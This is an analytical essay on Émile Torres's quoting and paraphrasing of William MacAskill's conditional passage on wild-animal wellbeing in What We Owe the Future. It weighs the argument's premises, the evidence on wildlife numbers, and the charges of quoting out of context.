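# Émile Torres's reading of the wild-animal passage in William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

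## What MacAskill wrote

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill writes that if wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing, then humanity's growth has been good from those animals' perspective. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, said in *Highway to Hell*, a Population Balance podcast episode, that MacAskill writes in the book that our destruction of the environment "might actually be net positive". Defenders of effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found, accuse Torres of quoting out of context. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* makes this accusation, but about a sentence by a different philosopher, Nick Bostrom.

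### The author, the book and the critic

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. MacAskill, born in 1987, co-founded several of its main organisations, including Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. When 80,000 Hours (2022) interviewed him for the book's release that August, he was also an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation. He is a vegetarian out of concern for animals.

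What We Owe the Future argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. MacAskill's case has three steps: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. The second step depends on very long timespans. In the book's *End Notes*, he cautiously estimates that humans could go on living on Earth for perhaps five hundred million years, and he dates the origin of our species to about three hundred thousand years ago. Some longtermists hold the stronger view that the long-term future is *the* key priority, not just one of several. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of the book, Torres and the philosopher Rupert Read call the two versions moderate and radical. They report that MacAskill has some sympathy for the radical one but accept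 that the book defends the moderate one.

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", considered themselves a longtermist and an effective altruist for roughly the first decade of their career. On the Population Balance podcast, they recall writing for the longtermist side. They later left and turned against both. *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a Current Affairs interview with the magazine's editor Nathan J. Robinson, describes Torres as "a prominent public critic" of the two ideas.

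### Why a chapter about the future turns to animals

In chapter 9, "Will the Future Be Good or Bad?", MacAskill asks a question on which the rest of the book depends. He sees two broad ways to improve the long-term future. People can help civilisation survive, which adds to the quantity of future life, or they can change its course, which improves the quality. If the coming centuries will hold more misery than happiness, preventing human extinction prolongs something bad. MacAskill expects the future to be good on balance, partly because people are more willing to bring about good things than bad ones.

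To reach any such verdict, MacAskill has to say when a life counts as positive or negative and how lives add up.

A net-negative life, which MacAskill calls "worse than nothing", contains more bad than good for the one who lives it. An animal that feeds well for a summer and then dies slowly of parasites has had a net-negative life if the suffering of its death outweighs the good of the summer. The comparison is with never having lived, and only the animal's own experience counts. An insect's life can therefore be net-negative even if it pollinates an orchard and feeds a bird.

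The adding up comes from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding good lives improves it and adding bad lives worsens it. For the claim about good lives, Read and Torres quote MacAskill's short argument that good lives are good and "more of a good thing is better". They think this reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If 100 people each have a happiness of 100, the sum is 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring it to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people with a happiness of only 1 would bring it to 30,000. The total view therefore ranks the second option higher, which Read and Torres expect most readers to reject.

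The passage about wild animals depends on the total view's claim that adding miserable lives makes the world worse. For example, adding 20,000 creatures at minus 1 each to a world with a total of 10,000 lowers the total to minus 10,000. This claim is much easier to accept than the claim that adding happy lives makes the world better. Someone can doubt the claim about happy lives and still accept the one about miserable lives, so Read and Torres's objection to the total view barely affects this part of the reasoning.

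The wellbeing of any creature that can feel, human or not, adds to or subtracts from the total, so MacAskill includes a section called "Nonhuman Animals" in the chapter.

### Farmed animals, fish and neurons

The section discusses farmed animals before wild ones. *Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations* (2024), a class blog post on the chapter, quotes the figures from page 208. In 2018 people killed more than 79 billion land vertebrates for food, including 69 billion adult chickens and 3 billion male chicks. Fish farms slaughter around 100 billion fish a year. MacAskill describes the crowding, disease and mutilations without anaesthetic, and considers chickens probably worse off than cattle and pigs. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* quotes him calling animal farming a "society-wide production of a monstrous volume of suffering".

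MacAskill says it is difficult to determine how much that suffering weighs against human happiness. He points to research on capacity for welfare, meaning how good or how bad a creature's life can get. As a stopgap, he proposes "a very rough heuristic" of weighting animals' interests by the number of neurons they have. By his figures, a beetle has about 50,000 neurons, a chicken 200 million, and a human 80 billion. By this measure, one human counts for as much as 400 chickens or 1.6 million beetles, and the 25 billion chickens alive at any one time count for about as much as 62 million people.

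By this measure, humans outweigh all farmed animals, including farmed fish, by thirty to one. The farmed animals' interests are therefore fairly small compared with ours, even though MacAskill calls the wellbeing of farmed land animals "decisively negative". Wild fish, however, outweigh humans by seventeen to one.

That second ratio makes wild animals hard to ignore in a chapter on whether the world is good or bad. If humans count as 1 and wild fish as 17, the fish would cancel all of humanity's wellbeing even if their lives were, for their weight, only about a seventeenth as bad as human lives are good. MacAskill does not conclude that their lives are that bad. According to Reason, he finds it hard to tell whether most wild fish, especially prey fish, have anything like positive wellbeing.

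Few of the book's critics accept its weighting of animals by neuron count. In their 2025 chapter *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit call current attempts at neuron weighting, including MacAskill's, unconvincing. They also complain that he gives animals a single subsection of one chapter, when there are more than 100,000 vertebrates for every human. Read and Torres object that having fewer neurons can make suffering worse. A deer with its leg in a trap cannot understand what is happening to it, or that the pain may soon end. This seems a good objection to treating neurons as a measure of how much a creature can suffer. Read and Torres also suspect MacAskill of using the count to make animal suffering look small next to ours. The numbers only partly support this suspicion, because the count reduces the weight of farmed animals but gives wild fish far more weight than all of humanity.

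Before the passage, MacAskill also compares a turtle ripped apart by a killer whale with one strangled by the plastic rings of a six-pack, and says the first feels no less pain. The example counters the habit of caring about animal deaths only when people cause them.

### The passage and its five limits

The wording below comes from a long quotation in an online discussion of the book. Readers who cite pages place the passage between pages 209 and 213, so it is within about five pages of the farming figures.

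The passage is four sentences long. In the first, MacAskill reports that studies, on balance, suggest human activity has probably reduced the numbers of both vertebrates and invertebrates over the last forty years, though "the evidence is limited and somewhat conflicting". He then says that how we should evaluate the decline depends on our view of how well wild animals' lives go. In the third sentence, he grants that it is "very natural and intuitive" to see humanity's impact on wild animals as "a great moral loss".

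The whole dispute is over the fourth sentence, which starts with "But". MacAskill writes that if wild animals' lives are "worse than nothing on average", then "the enormous growth and expansion of Homo sapiens has been a good thing", at least when judged "from the perspective of the wild animals themselves". He considers the condition "plausible (though uncertain)" and calls the result a "dizzying conclusion".

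Five bits of wording hold that sentence in, and they do different jobs.

The first is "if", which MacAskill uses to assert a link between two claims. A person can accept the link without accepting either claim. A reader who believes that most wild animals enjoy their lives can therefore agree with the conditional. By the same reasoning, that reader would conclude that human expansion has been bad for wild animals, since it has left fewer good lives.

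MacAskill calls the condition "plausible (though uncertain)", so he thinks there is a fair chance that it is true but does not present it as his settled belief. Elsewhere in the section, according to Reason, he finds it unclear "whether wild animals have positive wellbeing or not", and he was similarly cautious when interviewers asked him about the book. Still, a defender who describes the sentence as pure supposition slightly understates how plausible MacAskill finds the condition.

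"On average" means the premise is about wild animals taken together, not elephants or any one elephant. An average can be negative while many individuals do well. For example, nine animals at minus 2 and one at plus 10 average minus 0.8. This leaves a gap in the argument, because if the animals that human expansion removed were mostly those doing well, their loss could be bad even though the average across all wild animals was negative. The sentence also doesn't specify how to weight different animals. If each animal counted equally, insects and newly hatched fish would dominate the average, while weighting by neuron count would give larger animals more influence.

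The phrase "from the perspective of the wild animals themselves" is probably the most important of the five. The sensible reading is that MacAskill is counting only the wellbeing of wild animals for the moment, since animals that never existed have no literal perspective. He leaves out what people lose when a forest goes, including their livelihoods and a stable climate, and any value that a species or a landscape might have in its own right. He also leaves out farmed animals. The human expansion that reduced the number of wild animals also produced the billions of chickens he discusses a few pages earlier, and a verdict from the perspective of all animals would have to include them. The sentence therefore covers only one of many considerations, and MacAskill does not weigh the others there.

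Finally, the judgement is limited to the past. MacAskill writes that human growth "has been" a good thing, on the stated condition. One critic of the book quotes the line with "is a good thing", which makes it sound much more like an endorsement of what people are doing now. The longer quotation reads "has been", as does Read and Torres's own.

The studies in the first sentence cover forty years, whereas the growth and expansion of *Homo sapiens* spans the species' whole history. Read and Torres report, disapprovingly, that in the book MacAskill blames our distant ancestors for the extinction of most of the megafauna, the very large animals that once lived across much of the world, and treats this as the main cause of the decline in wild animals. But the evidence he puts next to the "dizzying conclusion" covers only the last few decades, and he describes it as thin.

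## Why fewer wild animals could be better if their lives are bad

MacAskill does not lay out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The average wild animal has a net-negative life.
2. If bad lives never happen, things go better for animals.
3. Human growth has reduced the number of wild animals.
4. So human growth has been good from the wild animals' perspective.

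He calls the first premise plausible and the third probable, and the second follows from the total view. But the conclusion can be false even if all three are true, as a numerical example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 fish hatch in a lake. Within days 990 of them die, and each of those short lives has a value of −1. The other 10 grow up and live well, at +50 each. The total is −990 + 500 = −490. If something halves the population and changes nothing else, 495 fish die young and 5 survive. The total is then −245, which is still bad but better than −490.

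If the survivors' lives are instead worth +150 each, the total for 1,000 hatchlings is +510, and halving the population would halve that total. The death rate is 99% in both cases. Only the value of a survivor's life has changed, and the total is positive whenever that value is above +99.

In a third version, the survivors start at +50 again, but whatever halves the population also pollutes the lake. The 500 remaining fish average −1.2 each, compared with −0.49 for the original thousand. The total falls from −490 to −600, so there is more suffering even though there are fewer fish.

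| Case | Total with 1,000 hatchlings | Total with 500 | Effect of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors at +50 | −490 | −245 | Better |
| Survivors at +150 | +510 | +255 | Worse |
| Survivors at +50, then pollution lowers the average to −1.2 | −490 | −600 | Worse |

In the polluted lake example, all three premises are true but the conclusion is false. The argument therefore works only if human growth did not make the remaining animals' lives much worse. With these numbers, those lives would have to become twice as bad to cancel the gain.

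### Are most wild lives bad?

The main argument for the first premise is based on how many young most animals have. In a stable population, each parent has on average one offspring that survives to adulthood. Elephants have only a handful of young, but an Atlantic cod can produce two million eggs, so nearly all of its young must die before adulthood. Biologists call species that reproduce this way r-selected, and they include many fish, amphibians and invertebrates. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that these young generally die painfully, from hunger, bad weather or conflicts with other animals, before they have had much chance to enjoy anything. Because the young so outnumber the adults, contented adults may do little to raise average wellbeing.

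The case also once had mathematical support from a 1995 evolutionary model by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which implied that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Groff fixed errors in the model and found that the corrected version left "only ambiguity as to whether suffering or enjoyment predominates in nature". Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, complain that people still cite the original and mostly ignore the correction.

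Their own reply to the argument from early death is that nobody can infer from a death rate how the lives felt. A young fish may feed and explore for a few days, then die instantly in a predator's mouth. Being caught may also hurt less than it appears to. When experimenters exposed rats to a cat, the rats became less sensitive to pain. A drug that blocks opioids reversed the effect, which suggests that the rats' bodies were making their own painkillers.

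Browning and Veit also think that evolution tends to pair bad feelings with good ones. Hunger drives an animal to look for food, and the pleasure of eating rewards it for finding some. This seems a good reply for animals that live a while, but a much weaker one for a hatchling that starves without ever eating. For the very young, they suggest that larvae may feel little, since their brains and sense organs are often undeveloped. They also suggest that a capacity to suffer would be wasted on an animal whose survival is mostly luck. They admit that this is speculative.

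Browning and Veit test their view on the cod, using figures from Horta. They assume that 10% of two million eggs hatch, and that each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for 10 seconds before it dies. This adds up to about 2.3 days of extreme suffering. Two fish survive and live 16 years each. Even if the survivors' lives are barely positive, at 0.1 on a scale where the hatchlings' suffering is 100, Browning and Veit calculate that pleasure outweighs suffering more than eight times over. Their stated inputs actually give a ratio of about five, so pleasure still outweighs suffering. But suffering would outweigh pleasure if the hatchlings suffered for a minute instead of 10 seconds, or if they were as sentient as adults.

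Nobody knows these numbers. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023), a guide from an organisation that promotes research on the subject, describes "tremendous uncertainty" about how to identify which wild animals have net-negative lives. In *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science*, Elliott and Graham (2026) set out core principles for a discipline that would study how wild animals feel. Scientists cannot measure feelings directly, but according to the review *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world*, they can infer them from behaviour, bodily signs and cognitive tests. For example, thermal cameras can detect stress in wild birds and mammals in as little as ten seconds, because a stressed animal's surface cools as blood moves to its core.

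This falls far short of an average over all wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative lists the shortage of validated indicators for particular species as one difficulty. Abraham Rowe, who co-founded the organisation, writes in *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026) that people lack the knowledge to predict what their interventions will do or to measure whether they work. The premise also depends heavily on newly hatched fish and insects, and thermal images of a bird reveal very little about them.

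Browning and Veit conclude that it is at least as plausible that pleasure dominates in nature as that suffering does. In their 2025 chapter, they call wild animal suffering obviously widespread but doubt that it outweighs the good. Horta thinks informed guesses suggest that it does. MacAskill's "plausible (though uncertain)" seems a fair description of the premise that wild animals' lives are bad.

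### Can it be better never to exist?

The second premise compares a life with no life at all, which some philosophers think makes no sense. They argue that something is better for an animal only if it leaves that animal better off than it would otherwise have been, and that a fish that never hatches is not better off because it never exists.

One answer is to compare whole outcomes instead of the two possible fates of one fish. A lake in which 990 fish have miserable lives can be worse than an empty lake, even though the empty lake contains nobody who is better off. The total view compares outcomes this way, so it doesn't need the disputed comparison. However, MacAskill rather invites the objection by writing of "the perspective of the wild animals themselves", which sounds like a claim about what is better *for* particular animals.

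Many people also seem to accept the premise when they shop. Wild Animal Initiative mentions people who eat plant-based diets in the hope that farms will breed fewer hens for battery cages. These people believe they are preventing something bad, although the hens will never exist. Anyone who rejects the premise has to explain why that belief is mistaken or find another reason for the diet.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Browning and Veit discuss, denies that one creature's pleasure can make up for another's agony. This conflicts with the total view, but it doesn't obviously help the wild animals' defenders. When the survivors in the lake were at +150, halving the population was a loss only because ten good lives outweighed 990 bad ones. If good lives can't compensate for other animals' bad ones, the case for the smaller population is stronger, because 495 fewer fish would have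 bad lives.

Some people value species or wildness for their own sake. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, review the criticisms of managing nature mainly for the welfare of individual animals. They report that many environmental ethicists think ecosystems have several kinds of value that can't be reduced to welfare. On such a view, the disappearance of a species can be a loss even if its members were miserable.

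Sandler and Palmer also describe a reductio ad absurdum, an attempt to refute a view by showing that it has an absurd conclusion. If wild animals fare very badly, people cannot do much about it, and welfare takes priority over environmental values, then the massive depletion of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would seem to be good. MacAskill reaches nearly the same conclusion and calls it "dizzying".

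MacAskill's conclusion doesn't require welfare to take priority over other values, because it concerns only how things go for wild animals. A conservationist can mourn a lost species and still agree that fewer bad lives are better for the animals, without accepting that the loss was good overall.

Some critics in the same review think welfare includes more than what an animal feels, such as whether it lives as its kind naturally does. Their view bears more on whether wild animals' lives are bad overall than on whether preventing bad lives is an improvement. It would make an adult wolf's life count as better, but probably not that of a fish that dies two days after hatching.

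Even if wild animals' lives are bad, having fewer animals is not necessarily the best outcome. In their 2025 chapter, Browning and Veit consider reducing the number of wild animals desirable only if people cannot improve the animals' lives instead. In the lake example, removing every fish raises the total only from −490 to zero, while raising each of the ten survivors from +50 to +150 brings it to +510.

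### Have people reduced the number of wild animals?

The best-known figure comes from WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), which gives an average decline of 73% in monitored vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that the index averages rates of change across 35,803 populations. It doesn't measure how many individuals have been lost, so the figure doesn't mean there are 73% fewer animals. Half of the populations were declining, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The index excludes invertebrates.

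The average percentage decline across animal populations can be much larger than the percentage decline in the total number of animals. In *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) uses an example from the journalist Ed Yong in which 5,000 lions fall to 4,500, 500 tigers to 100, and 50 bears to 5. The average decline is 60%, but the total number of animals falls by only 17%.

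*Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines total numbers of individuals in repeated surveys of 4,748 sites. The researchers found no overall trend on land, moderate evidence of an increase of about 0.7% a year at sea, and weaker evidence of an increase in fresh water. Species that had been common at the start mostly declined on land and at sea. The result for land surprised the researchers because other studies have found falling numbers of birds and insects, and they have no clear explanation for the difference. The survey series covered about 16 years on average, and surveys that return to the same sites may miss places that people have cleared altogether. Still, the findings make it harder to claim that human growth has obviously left fewer animals.

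The decline is much clearer for wild mammals and birds. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) puts the combined weight of wild mammals in the 1850s at about 200 million tonnes, and the Weizmann Institute, where part of the team works, says it has since fallen to 60 million. Our World in Data estimates that it has fallen by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years. That estimate fits MacAskill's reference to the whole expansion of *Homo sapiens* better than the forty years of evidence he cites does. Weight is a poor guide to the number of animals, since one large whale outweighs millions of mice. For birds, Tomasik quotes an estimate that by 1990 people had reduced the number of breeding birds worldwide by between a fifth and a quarter from its level before agriculture.

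Insects outnumber all of these, at around a billion billion by Tomasik's estimate, but the evidence on whether they are declining conflicts. Traps in one German nature reserve caught 78% less insect mass in 2013 than in 1989. Tomasik points out that such traps mainly catch flying insects, and asks whether small soil animals, such as mites and springtails, have held steady or increased. The evidence is mixed even for flying insects. *Cinderella Biodiversity* (Bourhis, Milne and colleagues, 2026) reports increasing abundance among seldom-recorded flying insects and airborne spiders, based on more than 600,000 previously unidentified specimens from thirty years of trap catches at four British sites.

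The argument has a worse problem than patchy data, because the case that wild lives are bad is strongest for small animals with huge numbers of young, while the case that people have reduced wild numbers is strongest for mammals and birds. Mammals and birds have far fewer young and, if Horta and Rozas are right about reproduction, typically better lives. So the animals that people prevented from existing may have been mostly ones that would have had good lives, and MacAskill's "on average" does not rule this out.

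Horta and Rozas themselves expect climate change to have the opposite effect. Warming will make cold regions habitable, and the animals that spread fastest into new territory are those with many offspring. They think the number of land animals is likely to rise considerably, perhaps by more than the number in the oceans falls. They also think people overlook this because they confuse the number of species with the number of animals. If Horta and Rozas are right, further human growth could be bad for wild animals even if most of those animals have bad lives.

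### Adding farmed animals

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, has also tried to estimate humanity's combined effect on wild and farmed animals. He supposes that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds, a figure that might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that people have reduced the number of wild vertebrates by a conservative 10%. On these assumptions, humanity prevents about 50 billion wild mammals and birds from existing at any one time. There are also about 24 billion farmed animals. If each suffers twice as much as a wild one, they add as much suffering as 48 billion wild animals would, which roughly cancels out the reduction in wild-animal suffering.

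Which side is larger depends on how much each animal counts. If farmed animals suffer three times as much as wild ones, the farmed total rises to 72 billion. If insects count, the wild total can become far larger. In an essay last substantially revised in 2018, Tomasik weights animals by neurons and finds that the insects prevented from existing outweigh farmed chickens about a hundred to one. Weighting by body mass instead makes cattle alone roughly equal to the insects.

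If the estimate is roughly right, even someone who is sure that wild lives are bad can't claim that people have reduced the total suffering of mammals and birds, because farms have added about as much suffering as the loss of wild animals removed. This doesn't contradict MacAskill's sentence, which is only about wild animals.

Tomasik weighs the suffering that people prevent in the wild against the suffering they cause on farms. This offset also depends on the first premise. If wild mammals and birds have good lives on balance, people have prevented good lives in the wild and created bad ones on farms, so there is no gain to offset the harm of farming.

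## How Torres presents the passage, and the charge of missing context

Torres has given two full accounts of the passage, one written and one spoken. The written one is in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, the 2023 review with Rupert Read. It first appeared as a guest essay in the newsletter of the organisation Perspectiva, and the wording below follows the copy on Read's website. The spoken one is on the Population Balance podcast and dates from late 2023 at the earliest, since one of the hosts mentions Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which came out that October. Torres had therefore probably already worked with MacAskill's exact wording for the review when they paraphrased it on the podcast.

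### The quotation in the review

Read and Torres quote most of MacAskill's sentence, including the "if", the word "plausible", the "dizzying conclusion", the phrase about the animals' own perspective, and "has been". They replace "(though uncertain)" with an ellipsis and drop "on average" without marking the omission. Their quotation begins at the "if", so it leaves out MacAskill's statement that the evidence on animal numbers is limited and his concession that it is natural to see our effect on wildlife as a great moral loss.

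The ellipsis does little harm by itself, since "plausible" still shows that MacAskill isn't certain and the dots show that something is missing. Omitting "on average" is worse, because readers can't notice the omission without checking the book. Without those words, the premise appears to cover all wild animals, so a single elephant with a good life seems to refute it. The omission may be a copying error.

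The bigger changes are in the prose around the quotation. Read and Torres write that MacAskill "tends toward envisaging those animals' more or less complete replacement" by many more humans. They then introduce the quotation with "Here's what MacAskill says", as if it were evidence for this. But the sentence they quote is about what human growth has already done, and it contains no plan or prediction that people will replace the remaining animals. In the next paragraph, they call the replacement a "proposed near-elimination of the wild" and say MacAskill excuses it.

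Later in the review, Torres says that in the few places where MacAskill treats animals as mattering in themselves, "he judges their lives to be worse than nothing". This wording also omits MacAskill's "if" and "plausible". It is probably the most misleading line in the review, since anyone who has forgotten the quotation by then will take it for MacAskill's settled verdict. *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, also calls the conclusion controversial. But the post quotes the sentence in full and adds that MacAskill stresses his uncertainty in the book and in interviews.

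A real argument lies behind the claim about replacement, though Read and Torres only hint at it. MacAskill wants more people and more economic growth. Growth has displaced wild animals, and he thinks this may have been good for them. Someone who believes all that might not mind much if the remaining animals disappeared too. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is an inference from several of MacAskill's views, and the review presents it as something he says.

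The inference is also weaker than it looks. Read and Torres open the review with a vision of 10^45 digital people living in computer simulations across the Milky Way. Such a population wouldn't obviously need anyone to clear the Earth's forests, so wanting a vast future population doesn't commit MacAskill to getting rid of wild animals. In an interview quoted in the forum post, he says people don't fully understand the environment and that he would be "pretty wary" of paving it over.

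Read and Torres treat another of MacAskill's remarks similarly. He writes that how bad human extinction would be may depend on whether another "technologically capable species" would evolve and take our place. They report this as a belief that only such species are valuable, so a biosphere without one would be worthless. That doesn't follow, because someone can think the end of civilisation would be an enormous loss and still think that fish matter. MacAskill evidently does, since his neuron count gives wild fish more weight than humanity.

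### What changes on the podcast

On Population Balance, Torres summarises the sentence without quoting it. They say MacAskill writes that our destruction of the environment might be "net positive", because we care about suffering in other creatures as well as in humans, there is a lot of suffering in the wild, and fewer wild animals means less of it. On this reasoning, razing forests and polluting the oceans may sound bad, but it "just means there are fewer wild animals to suffer". Torres adds that, taken to its limit, the reasoning may lead to getting rid of the biosphere altogether.

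| The book | The 2023 review | The podcast |
|---|---|---|
| "if" | Kept in the quotation, dropped in a later paraphrase | "might", and a mention of "a premise" |
| "plausible (though uncertain)" | "plausible …" | "debatable" |
| "on average" | Missing, with no mark | Missing |
| "from the perspective of the wild animals themselves" | Kept | Missing, with "net positive" in its place |
| "has been" | Kept | Environmental destruction in general, then the future |

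"Net positive" is the most serious change. A listener would take it to mean that MacAskill weighed all the gains and losses and found the gains larger, but he weighed only those for wild animals. If a biologist said that closing a town's only factory would be good for the fish downstream, a newspaper that reported her as calling the closure net positive would owe her a correction, even if she had never mentioned the workers.

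Torres also changes the premise. MacAskill's condition is that wild animals' lives are worse than nothing on average, but Torres replaces it with the much weaker claim that there is a lot of suffering in the wild. Browning and Veit, for example, accept the weaker claim but doubt the stronger one.

The two premises can give opposite results. If 100 deer each have 8 units of pleasure and 3 of suffering, halving the herd cuts total suffering from 300 to 150, which is an improvement by the reasoning on the podcast. But it also cuts total wellbeing from 500 to 250, which is a loss by MacAskill's reasoning. Torres attributes to MacAskill an argument he doesn't make, which would favor eliminating wild animals even if their lives were good on balance.

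In Torres's favour, they call the point about suffering "debatable", and their "might" partly conveys the condition in MacAskill's "if". People also compress things in a live interview. But "debatable" sounds like Torres's own comment on the premise, so a listener wouldn't guess that MacAskill had expressed doubts himself.

Replacing "the enormous growth and expansion of Homo sapiens" with "our destruction of the environment" is easier to defend, since clearing land is one of the main ways a growing population leaves less room for wildlife. But Torres's phrase is too broad. It also covers pollution, which can leave animals alive but worse off, as in the polluted lake, and MacAskill's reasoning doesn't support that.

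Torres doesn't quite attribute the idea of getting rid of the biosphere to MacAskill. They call it "the limit" of the reasoning and put a "maybe" in front of it. But they have just been explaining what he writes, and they never signal that the extrapolation is their own.

### Objections that don't depend on the misquotation

Some of Read and Torres's objections to MacAskill would stand even if they had quoted the passage in full. The best of these concerns fish. MacAskill notes that most wild animals, by neuron count, are fish, and gives reasons for thinking that fish have especially bad lives compared with land animals. Read and Torres reply that fish predominate only because people have wiped out an even larger share of the land animals, and they complain that he never considers reversing this by rewilding much of the Earth.

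Oddly, this objection is strongest when "on average" is restored to the sentence, because an average depends on the mix of animals. Suppose all wild fish together have a wellbeing of −10 and all wild land animals +6. The total is −4, so the average is negative. If rewilding doubles the number of land animals, and they live as well as before, the total becomes +2 and the average turns positive. On these numbers, the average is negative partly because people removed animals with good lives, so it would be strange to count that removal as a favour to wild animals.

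It is unclear whether the real numbers are anything like this. If Our World in Data's estimate of an 85% fall in the combined weight of wild mammals is right, a full recovery would multiply that weight by nearly seven. Read and Torres don't say how far ahead the fish were to begin with, so "only" is too strong. Rewilding might also bring back huge numbers of small animals that die young. Still, the objection shows that MacAskill's sentence about human growth needs some account of which animals that growth removed, and that he doesn't give one.

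Read and Torres's objection about habitat is less damaging to the passage. They mostly accept that our distant ancestors killed off the megafauna, but they argue that wild animals would have regained their former biomass if modern people hadn't taken over their habitat. This is a fair point about blame, because people who prevent a recovery share responsibility for the continuing loss. But it doesn't weaken MacAskill's conditional claim, because if wild lives are bad on average, modern habitat loss has prevented even more bad lives.

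Read and Torres also say that more than 1% of the Earth's wildlife disappears each year. Xu and colleagues found no overall decline in survey series that averaged 16 years, whereas a loss of 1% a year would reduce numbers by about 15% over that time. Those surveys don't settle the matter, but Read and Torres state the figure with more confidence than the evidence supports.

In criticizing neuron counts, Read and Torres also suggest that animals may be capable of kinds of bliss that people find hard to sustain or even imagine. If so, MacAskill could be underestimating the good in wild lives as well as misjudging whose lives matter most. They offer this only as a possibility, but the case for thinking that wild lives are bad also depends on guesses about how animals feel, so MacAskill can't dismiss their suggestion just for being speculative.

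Keeping the qualifications doesn't guarantee a careful reading. An online essay by another critic, who reads the book as colonialist, keeps both "on average" and "plausible (though uncertain)", though it changes "has been" to "is". The critic still concludes that MacAskill thinks we are doing animals a favour by driving them to extinction, and accuses him of a double standard in which people should make humans slightly happy and multiply them but shouldn't even try to make animals slightly happy.

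A commenter replied that the same rule covers humans and wild animals. If people can make wild animals' lives good, a world with many fairly happy animals is better on the total view than one with fewer, happier animals and less wellbeing overall. This answers the charge of a double standard, at least as a matter of theory.

The critic's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an ecosystem people have damaged may contain more drawn-out suffering than a thriving one, even with fewer animals in it. The critic reasons that a predator kills quickly and the victim's body releases endorphins that dull the pain, while an animal whose habitat people have ruined is more likely to starve, which takes much longer. This is the same gap in MacAskill's reasoning that the polluted lake exposed. The critic gives no figures, but the argument doesn't depend on misreading the book.

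### What Torres's critics were complaining about

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, made the most detailed charge of missing context in a reply to two essays that Torres published in 2021, in *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*. Those essays predate *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in August 2022, so none of Balwit's complaints can be about the wild-animal sentence. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reproduced about half of the reply and inserted answers between the paragraphs.

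One complaint concerns Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future) should be priority number one, two, three and four. Torres left out the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Torres replies that they were criticising a view, not Bostrom, and that this kind of utilitarianism is integral to it. That works as a defence of the criticism but not of the quotation, because readers of the essay still couldn't see that Bostrom had limited his claim to standard utilitarians.

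Balwit also objects to Torres's use of Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Torres agrees that context matters, but says that in the context of Bostrom's work as a whole, those words do "virtually zero work". This is a sensible standard, because leaving out a qualification matters less if it never affects the author's conclusions.

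The dispute over Nick Beckstead is a bit different, because Torres kept his qualification. In his PhD thesis, Beckstead finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". Balwit points out that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. Torres answers that a theory has gone seriously wrong if it favours the rich even in principle. Similarly, they argue, a theory on which we should kill babies would be bad even if there were always practical reasons not to kill them.

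These complaints rest on a more general one, that Torres treats statements from academic philosophy as advice for everyday action. Balwit jokes that by this standard we should worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Torres replies that research on existential risk is meant to change the world, and that it has already influenced people as powerful as Elon Musk. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a later general reply to Torres, raises the same issue, taking Torres's main argument to be about wild thought experiments and what they might imply about how to act.

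The next complaint came after the book but concerns a different article, *Understanding 'longtermism'* (Torres, 2022), published in Salon on 20 August. In it, Torres attacks MacAskill's views on underpopulation, cloned scientists and fossil fuels. Torres also mentions that the number of wild vertebrates fell by 60% between 1970 and 2014. The wild-animal sentence would have fit naturally there, but they don't seem to use it. Atsina, a forum user who hadn't read Torres before, wrote that much of the criticism seemed cherry-picked and out of context, though a strong version of it would be worth having. Atsina didn't specify in the post which quotations were at fault.

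Torres's treatment of fossil fuels does seem to fit the complaint about missing context. Torres writes that MacAskill's reason for leaving coal and oil in the ground is that people may need them to rebuild after a collapse. The lines Torres quotes also give another reason, that a warmer world may itself make recovery harder. This is a fair criticism of how Torres handles fossil fuels, but it has no bearing on how they handle wild animals.

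The Read–Torres review got more downvotes than upvotes when someone shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. One commenter explained that people there didn't think Torres argued in good faith. The longest comment was about the thought experiment at the end of the review, which compares 20 billion people who all live at once and trash everything with 10 billion who live over 300,000 years, a million per generation. Read and Torres write that longtermists "would surely argue" for the larger number. The commenter wanted a quote from a real longtermist saying so, and joked that by the same method one could say Torres would surely want 99.99% of humanity in cryosleep, so that only a million people were awake at a time.

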